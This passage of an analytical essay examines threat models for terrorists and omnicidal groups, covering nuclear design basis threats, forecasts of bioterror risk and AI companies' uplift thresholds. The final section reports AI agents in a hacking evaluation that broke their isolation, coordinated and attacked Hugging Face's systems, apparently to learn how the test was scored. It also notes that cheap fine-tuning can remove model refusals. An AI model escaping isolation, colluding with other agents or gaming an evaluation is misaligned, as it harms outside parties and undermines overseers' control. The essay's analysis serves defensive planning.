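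Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

### Is the past a reliable guide?

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres objects that Pinker relies on a past in which powerful weapons were hard to obtain. Technologies with both peaceful and violent uses are becoming more powerful and easier to get, so the share of would-be killers with the necessary skill may rise even if human nature stays the same. Similarly, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that it is hard to predict the future from the past when a trend is exponential. He also fears that the world may come to depend on restraining the least controlled person in the least controlled country.

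Torres adds that the historical record is biased, because nobody would survive to study a catastrophe that killed everyone. People will therefore always find that none has happened, however likely it was. This is true, but survivors can still record failed attempts and attacks that killed a few thousand people. If many capable groups had tried to end the world, we should expect to find more near misses than we do.

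In a reply to Bostrom also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He has yet to see a data series that supports the often-repeated claim that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computer attacks allow ever fewer people to do ever more harm. The record of terrorism supports him so far, since no terrorist attack has killed more people than those of 11 September 2001. But deaths would not necessarily rise gradually before a sudden breakthrough. In Bostrom's thought experiment, home-made nuclear bombs would have killed no one until someone published the method.

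Biology provides the best evidence that some of the necessary skills are spreading. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that in 2017 the company Tonix reported synthesising horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. They also describe an annual competition in which school and university students engineer organisms in ways that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have managed several years earlier. Experts disagree about how much this helps an attacker. Some stress that practical obstacles remain and much about genetics is still unknown. In a 2018 study, the American National Academies found several bottlenecks but expected people to overcome most or all of them in time.

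Skill also consists of several abilities. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, including having the idea, carrying it out, testing it and avoiding capture. An attacker who fails at any step fails altogether. Suppose there are six steps, and an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of completing each one while a government programme has an 80 per cent chance. The amateur has a one in a million chance of completing all six, and the government programme has about a 26 per cent chance. Four government programmes would be about as dangerous as a million amateurs, if they had the same aim. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that a few powerful actors probably pose more of the risk than many weak ones.

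If new tools raised the amateur's chance at each of the six steps from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of completing them all would rise 64-fold. If the tools made one step certain and left the other five unchanged, it would rise only tenfold. Torres's argument is therefore strongest if technology makes every step easier, and weaker if it helps with knowledge but not with laboratory work or secrecy.

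### Three ways to cause a catastrophe

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists might end humanity or civilisation. Rather than multiplying fractions, they judge how much each depends on the desire to do so, on capability and on luck.

An attack is the most obvious route. They think an engineered disease is the only existing weapon of this kind that terrorists could even plausibly make and use on their own, because it spreads by itself. But it would have to overcome quarantines, vaccines, and natural limits on how deadly and contagious diseases can be. They put the immediate risk from superintelligent AI and self-copying tiny robots at zero because neither exists.

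An attack can also be indirect. Terrorists could hardly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but they might trick governments into using theirs, by interfering with a missile warning system or by staging an attack and planting evidence against a rival country. This would probably work only during a severe crisis, and only if the leaders on both sides reacted as the terrorists hoped.

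Sabotaging protective measures is a different route that needs far less skill. A shorter version of the argument, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, describes a scenario in which NASA is about to launch a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A religious leader who thinks God sent the asteroid drives a truck bomb to the launch pad. Half the explosives fail to go off, but the repairs take three weeks, which is too long to save the mission. Many terrorist groups could easily carry out such a bombing, but it would be catastrophic only because an asteroid was already on its way. In most other cases, the protective work could resume after an attack. If terrorists attacked a climate summit, for example, governments could meet again later.

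Some saboteurs might not want a catastrophe. Radical environmentalists might attack a project to cool the planet because they object to interfering with nature, and nationalists might wreck a peace agreement between two nuclear powers because they dislike its terms.

Terrorists can also raise the risk without intending to, through what Kallenborn and Ackerman call systemic harm. For example, after a limited biological attack, governments might restrict research that scientists would later need to stop a natural pandemic. A large attack might divert money and attention from other dangers for years, as the attacks of 2001 did in the United States. A government might also remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system in its rush to catch the attackers.

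Their discussion gives roughly these ratings:

| Route | Must the terrorists want a catastrophe? | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Yes | Extraordinary | Lower than for the other routes |
| Indirect attack | Yes | Very high | High |
| Sabotage | Often, but not always | Usually modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | No | Anything from low to high | High, especially for simple attacks |

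In Pinker's terms, far more people have both the motive and the skill for sabotage or systemic harm, but any one success is much less likely to end civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe on this scale in the near to medium term by any of the three routes. They call their ratings preliminary, attach no probabilities to them, and warn that technical advances, including in AI, could lower the barriers considerably.

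### What forecasters expect

Other researchers have asked experts for probabilities. Torres cites an informal 2008 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimates were a 19 per cent chance of human extinction before 2100 and a 2 per cent chance of extinction by an engineered pandemic. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most experts.

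The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise in 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams for several months, and could win money for good arguments and accurate predictions. The median expert on biological risk put the chance that an engineered disease would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 per cent. Their estimates of the chance that such a disease would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were much closer, at 3 and 0.8 per cent. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

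In July 2025 the institute published a study that asked specifically about AI. Between December 2024 and February 2025 it questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI systems could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, these yearly risks would mean a total risk of about 3 and 14 per cent respectively. If there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' median yearly risk fell back to about 0.4 per cent. Individual answers varied widely around each median.

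Most of the experts had expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate had therefore applied almost from the start, unless governments and companies had taken the precautions. But the study includes no estimate of how many people want to end humanity. A human-caused epidemic can start with a laboratory accident or a government's weapon, and one that kills 100,000 people falls far short of ending humanity.

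The fivefold rise is also much smaller than the hundredfold rise in the invented example. The example assumed that a tool could supply all the missing skill, whereas the experts considered a system that had done well on one test. An attacker with good advice would still need materials, practical laboratory skill, secrecy and a reason to attack.

Pinker distrusts all such figures. He argues that a probability given for an extremely rare event mainly reflects "the assessor's subjective confidence", because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the results. He adds that people tend to overrate dangers that are vivid or easy to imagine. Torres replies that researchers in this field know about these biases, and that others, such as overconfidence, can make people underrate the danger. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters supports Pinker's complaint about precision,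 but the complaint applies equally to low numbers, including any that one might put into his own product of fractions.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared its 2022 forecasts with what had happened since. It found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate, so their records give little reason to believe one group over the other. Both groups had underestimated the progress of AI.

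## How threat models should treat actors who do not value survival

Nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten how many capable people want a catastrophe, but governments and companies still have to decide what to protect and how well. They can base those decisions on what attackers probably want or on what attackers could do. The choice matters most for groups with self-destructive goals, because they are rare, easy to misjudge and hard to deter.

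### Planning around intent

Many threat models multiply an actor's intent, capability and opportunity (the chance to reach a poorly protected target). An attack needs all three, so an analyst can set aside any group that clearly lacks one.

Suppose one group publishes manifestos calling for human extinction but has no scientific training, while another runs a good laboratory and seems peaceful. An analyst might give the first group a 90 per cent chance of wanting to attack, a 0.1 per cent chance of having the ability and a 10 per cent chance of finding an opportunity, which multiply to 0.009 per cent. For the laboratory group, the analyst might choose 0.1, 50 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 0.025 per cent. On these invented figures, the laboratory group is nearly three times as dangerous as the first, or nearly 30 times if the analyst has underestimated the laboratory group's intent tenfold.

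Planning around intent takes few resources because so few groups want a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that governments assign some intelligence or police officers to watch for groups that want to end the world. These officers would monitor terrorist groups with that aim, factions with that aim inside other terrorist groups, and apocalyptic organisations that have never used violence. Aum Shinrikyo was one of these non-violent organisations until 1989. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that monitoring peaceful believers is difficult in a country that protects religion and free speech.

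This approach is weak because outsiders often can't see a group's intent, which can change quickly. In 1987 Asahara was promising to prevent the end of the world, but after losing the 1990 election he and his senior followers set out to bring it about. A leader's goals can usually change much faster than the group can acquire laboratories and chemists.

### Planning around capability

The nuclear industry instead uses a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their weapons, skills and tactics. The site has to meet this standard even if nobody knows of a group planning an attack.

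The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, explains how to write such a description in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Officials first list possible adversaries and remove those who could not cause serious harm. They must not remove an adversary just because the site's present guards could stop it, since the operator might later dismiss them. Officials then consider motive. They may drop a capable adversary that seems not to want to attack, but the IAEA urges caution because the evidence about motive may be poor.

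The method still takes motive into account, but it requires much stronger evidence to rule a group out. Officials also should not build an imagined attacker from the most extreme features of several adversaries, such as one group's weapons and another's fanaticism, unless a real adversary could plausibly have them all. The IAEA leaflet *Design Basis Threat* presents the method as a way to protect sites without overdesigning them.

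The IAEA lists willingness to die among an attacker's characteristics, along with numbers, weapons and funding. It belongs on that list because it changes what an attacker can do. Guards have a second chance to stop a thief as he leaves with the stolen material, but a saboteur who is ready to die only has to reach the target.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires reactor operators to defend against trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed". The regulation still had this wording in July 2026, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

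Accounts differ on when American planners began to assume that attackers would accept death. The NRC claimed in 2007 that its design basis threats had always assumed it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, planners in the 1970s thought that terrorists would not die for their cause and that the intelligence agencies would detect any plot with more than a few members. By the 1990s, sites still had to defeat only three attackers helped by one inside informant. The NRC's own document is inconsistent, because it lists attackers' greater willingness to die among the changes the NRC made after the attacks of September 2001. A description of capability can contain hidden assumptions about motive, since planners who expect only small plots are assuming something about how many people would join a larger one.

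### Who should defend against what

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not publish the number of attackers it assumes. It chose the number partly by studying the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks. Some members of the public wanted sites to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC disagreed, noting that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams.

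Past attacks are a reasonable guide to how many people might storm a building, but a poorer guide to a group that wants a worldwide catastrophe, because hardly any recorded attackers had that aim.

The NRC also left some attacks out on purpose. About 820 of the 919 comments on its proposed rule asked it to consider steel shields or similar barriers against aircraft. The NRC decided that private guards could not reasonably be expected to fight off an airliner, so it left that task to the armed forces and airport security and told operators to prepare to limit the damage. The public debate was about which attacks a private company should have to pay to stop, and hardly at all about whether attackers might be ready to die. Nobody commented on the section about suicide attacks.

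The same argument resumed in June 2026, when the NRC proposed new security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The NRC said the rules would focus security on credible risks and reduce unnecessary burdens. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rules would let plant owners save money by weakening their defences against terrorists.

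### The cost of suspecting everyone

Some writers think powerful technology makes motive almost irrelevant. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger from artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually every task, is the power it would give whoever controls it. He grants that most people do not want to blow up the world and that watching the few who do would help. But many more people want power over others, and he expects competition between them to become very dangerous if a cheap means of mass destruction exists. He also thinks the wish to end the world is more common than people assume, although his main example is a single group, Aum.

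Capability is a much better basis for deciding which objects to protect than for judging which people are dangerous. A country has a limited number of reactors and can guard each one, but many thousands of scientists have dangerous biological knowledge, and nearly all of them are harmless.

Suppose 100,000 people could make a terrible weapon and ten of them want to. A screening programme that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be dangerous. The harmless ones might lose their jobs or security clearances, and some might leave the research that a country needs in an epidemic.

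Checks on materials spread the burden more thinly and don't require treating anyone as a suspect. The total burden is still significant. If all 100,000 people lost two hours a year to checks on what they ordered, that would add up to 200,000 hours, or roughly the work of 100 full-time employees.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* also describes how monitoring that a country needs against rogue actors could gradually help to create a totalitarian state. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that a government might use the fear of human extinction to excuse brutality, whether or not it believes in the danger. The martyr-state debate raised the further problem that treating an adversary state as suicidal can provoke a war.

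These drawbacks suggest using capability to decide how well to protect dangerous materials, because a wrong guess about motive could be disastrous, and using evidence of intent to decide which people or groups to investigate. Threat models should assume by default that attackers are ready to die, since this is common among terrorists and takes little effort to plan for. A wish to kill everyone is far rarer, so planning for it makes more sense where a single successful attack could kill millions.

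### Five goals and five defences

The right defence also depends on what kind of self-destructive goal a group has. The table below includes groups that only sacrifice some of their members, because defenders can easily mistake them for self-destructive ones. Its ratings are rough judgements based on the case histories.

| Group | Threat of punishment | Negotiation | Denial of means | Early detection | Limiting the damage |
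|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices members to win | Works on leaders only | Often useful | Limited | Fairly good | Useful |
| Ends only itself | Useless, may hasten deaths | May save some members | Almost useless | Difficult | Limited to rescue |
| Accepts ruin rather than yield | Weak, may backfire | Useful if it avoids humiliation | Strong if the weapons are few | Easy to find, hard to read | Useful |
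| Survivor-expecting | Some use | Useful mainly in a siege | Strong | Good if police look | Strong |
| Omnicidal | Almost useless | Almost useless | Strongest defence | Vital but difficult | Strong |

Deterrence by punishment fails against a suicide bomber but can work on the leaders who send him, because they have lives, money and territory to lose. Threats can't deter a group that plans only its own death, and a raid or an official visit may bring the deaths forward, as at Jonestown. The experiments on sacred values suggest that a group that would accept ruin rather than yield may become more defiant when threatened.

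A group that expects to survive has a future to protect, so threatening its leaders or its refuge may deter it somewhat. Aum dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 when it expected a raid. An omnicidal group cares about being stopped before it acts, but not about what happens to it afterwards, so the threat of arrest may make it slower and more secretive but won't change its mind.

Negotiation can work with a group that sacrifices members for territory or power, because another party can at least partly grant what it wants. Hamas and the Tamil Tigers both suspended suicide attacks during talks. If a group intends to die, negotiators may be able to get some people out, especially children. Three teenagers in the Solar Temple persuaded the adults to let them live. A group that would accept ruin rather than yield may settle if the terms spare its pride, so an apology can achieve more than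 money.

A group that expects survivors wants a purified world that nobody can offer it, but its members may still choose to live when the police surround them, as the leader of the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord did in 1985. An omnicidal group wants nothing that its opponents could give. Someone might persuade one of its members to doubt that killing everyone is right, but it would probably have to be someone the member trusts.

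Controls on materials make suicide bombings harder but do not end them, because groups can use ordinary explosives. Such controls do even less to stop a group from killing itself, which takes no rare equipment. Denying access to weapons can be decisive when a government would accept ruin but does not control the weapons. Castro wanted the Soviet Union to use its nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba, but the warheads were under Soviet command.

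Survivor-expecting and omnicidal groups both need a weapon far deadlier than a bomb, and very few materials and skills can produce one. Denying access to those materials and skills works best against an omnicidal group because its goal is the hardest to achieve. It needs a weapon that reaches everyone, whereas a survivor-expecting group might be content with the fall of civilisation.

How early a threat can be detected depends on the kind of actor. A group that repeatedly sends members to die has to recruit, train and pay people, which produces records and defectors. A group that will kill only itself may do nothing illegal until the last day, as Heaven's Gate showed, although worried relatives sometimes raise the alarm. A government that would accept ruin is easy to find, but outsiders may not know which demand it would refuse whatever the consequences.

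A group of any size that expects to survive the disaster leaves traces, including property, supplies and preparations for life afterwards. Police had several chances to notice the traces Aum left. Groups that want to kill everyone, including themselves, are probably very small and have no reason to prepare for life after the disaster. If they recruit, someone may go to the authorities, as two members of RISE did, but a person working alone has no accomplices who could report the plan.

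Good emergency medicine and strong buildings limit the damage from a suicide bombing by saving lives, which also makes the attack less useful to the group. When a group kills its own members, rescuers can save only those still alive when they arrive, as happened at Shakahola. If a government is willing to accept its country's ruin, shelters and quick communication between enemies can keep one strike from becoming a general war.

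Stocks of vaccines, protective equipment and reserve food supplies are useful against both kinds of group that want a worldwide catastrophe. They save lives, and they can discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This can work even on people who want to die, because someone with one chance to kill everybody has a reason not to waste it on a plan that will leave most people alive.

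### Fear of one's own weapon

A survivor-expecting group has a reason to avoid any weapon that might kill its own members. Suppose such a group values a purified world that includes its members at 100 points, the present world at 30, and a world in which everyone has died, including its members, at zero. It is considering releasing a disease that it is certain will spread everywhere. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the disease will kill its members too, releasing it is worth 80 points on average, so the group attacks. If it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, releasing the disease is worth only 20 points, so it waits. The group switches from attacking to waiting at 70 per cent, where releasing the disease is worth the same 30 points as the present world.

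An omnicidal group wants no survivors, so evidence that nobody can hide from a disease makes that disease more attractive as a weapon. A public warning that no shelter would protect against it might therefore restrain a group like Aum but encourage an omnicidal group, which is far rarer.

How much the wish to survive restrains a group depends on what the group believes, and some groups badly misjudge their chances. Aum's members thought they would live through a world war that would very probably have killed them. But they took the danger of their own weapons seriously, and the men who released sarin on the Tokyo subway carried an antidote.

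A group's wish to survive also stops restraining it once it believes it is safe from its own weapon. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a robotics company at war with its own government that secretly develops a disease and a vaccine. It releases the disease and offers the vaccine in return for its own safety, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The company wanted to live, and it could threaten everyone else because it thought it was protected. Investigators should therefore worry if a group seems to be secretly protecting its members against one particular disease. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that a group is safe, since an omnicidal group would not want a vaccine.

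### How the FBI classifies motive

In 2025 the FBI began to use a new category, the "nihilistic violent extremist". It applies to people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager, was one of the first people the FBI put in this category. According to Just Security, he had lived for weeks with his parents' bodies before police arrested him in March 2025, and investigators linked him to the Order of Nine Angles, a movement that mixes occultism with neo-Nazism.

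The "nihilistic" category is meant to solve a real problem. Zacharias Pieri, a political scientist, told PolitiFact that violent extremists often want to change a specific government policy, whereas nihilistic ones may have no clear objective. Ware (2025) argues in *A Terrorism of Vengeance* that the label fits many recent American attacks better than "left-wing" or "right-wing", including many school shootings that people do not usually count as terrorism.

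In *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, Clifford (2026) objects that the label is vague and misleading. Officials and researchers apply it to people who urge strangers online to kill themselves, people who produce images of child sexual abuse, and others whose conduct has little in common. The Casap case supports this objection because neo-Nazis usually have the goal of creating a new order after the old one falls.

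The definition is also too broad for a model of catastrophic threats. It covers anyone who hates society and wants it to collapse, but does not separate people who expect to rule afterwards from people who want nobody left alive. The two groups differ in which weapons they would be willing to use and whether they fear those weapons themselves. Investigators would learn more by also recording whether the suspect expects to survive and whether he wants anyone else to.

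### Which attackers AI developers have in mind

AI companies have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Most of their frameworks measure uplift, which is how much a tool adds to a person's ability to do harm. These frameworks describe attackers mainly by skill and resources, so they are closer to a design basis threat than to a study of motives.

Anthropic's system cards, which describe the tests it runs on its models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with only basic technical training in working with known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help to attackers, including moderately funded teams with expert support, with new weapons that could cause far worse disasters than any in the past. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards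 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may change.

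According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

None of these thresholds depends on whether the attacker wants to live. That is reasonable for judging a model, since a suicidal chemist needs the same technical help as any other. But an attacker's willingness to die matters when a company chooses its safeguards. Closing an account or reporting a user to the police may deter an extortionist, but someone who expects to die will be stopped only if the model refuses to help or the police arrive in time.

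AI models' refusals also offer limited protection. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. A rich group could easily afford this training.

### What a trial with novices can show

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the best experiment on AI help in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference on this main measure was not significant.

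The result is mildly reassuring about untrained people who used the models of mid-2025. But so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

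The trial provides little evidence about organised experts. A novice may fail for lack of manual skill, which advice can't quickly fix. A trained team already has that skill and may need help with a difficult design or with finding out why an experiment failed. Aum had money, laboratories and graduates, but put people with the wrong training in charge of its biological work. A good adviser might have pointed out some of their mistakes, but could not have made Asahara listen. The trial also gave participants a laboratory, so it did not test whether they could obtain materials or keep a secret for years.

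### AI agents as possible actors

Threat models may also need to include AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Critch and Tsimerman classify deliberate killing of all or almost all humans by whether a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system intends it. Their examples are fictional, but one recent incident shows that AI agents can organise around a goal that nobody meant to give them.

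In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

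Nothing here suggests that the agents wanted to destroy themselves or anyone else. But they were organised and capable, and nobody had planned for what they were trying to do, so a threat model based on familiar human motives might have missed them. Defection is also a weaker safeguard against such agents, because someone among 700 human conspirators would very probably defect, whereas agents that run on the same model may all make the same choice. Defenders can't assume that these agents fear punishment or have anything to bargain for, so limiting their access and monitoring them closely are safer defences.
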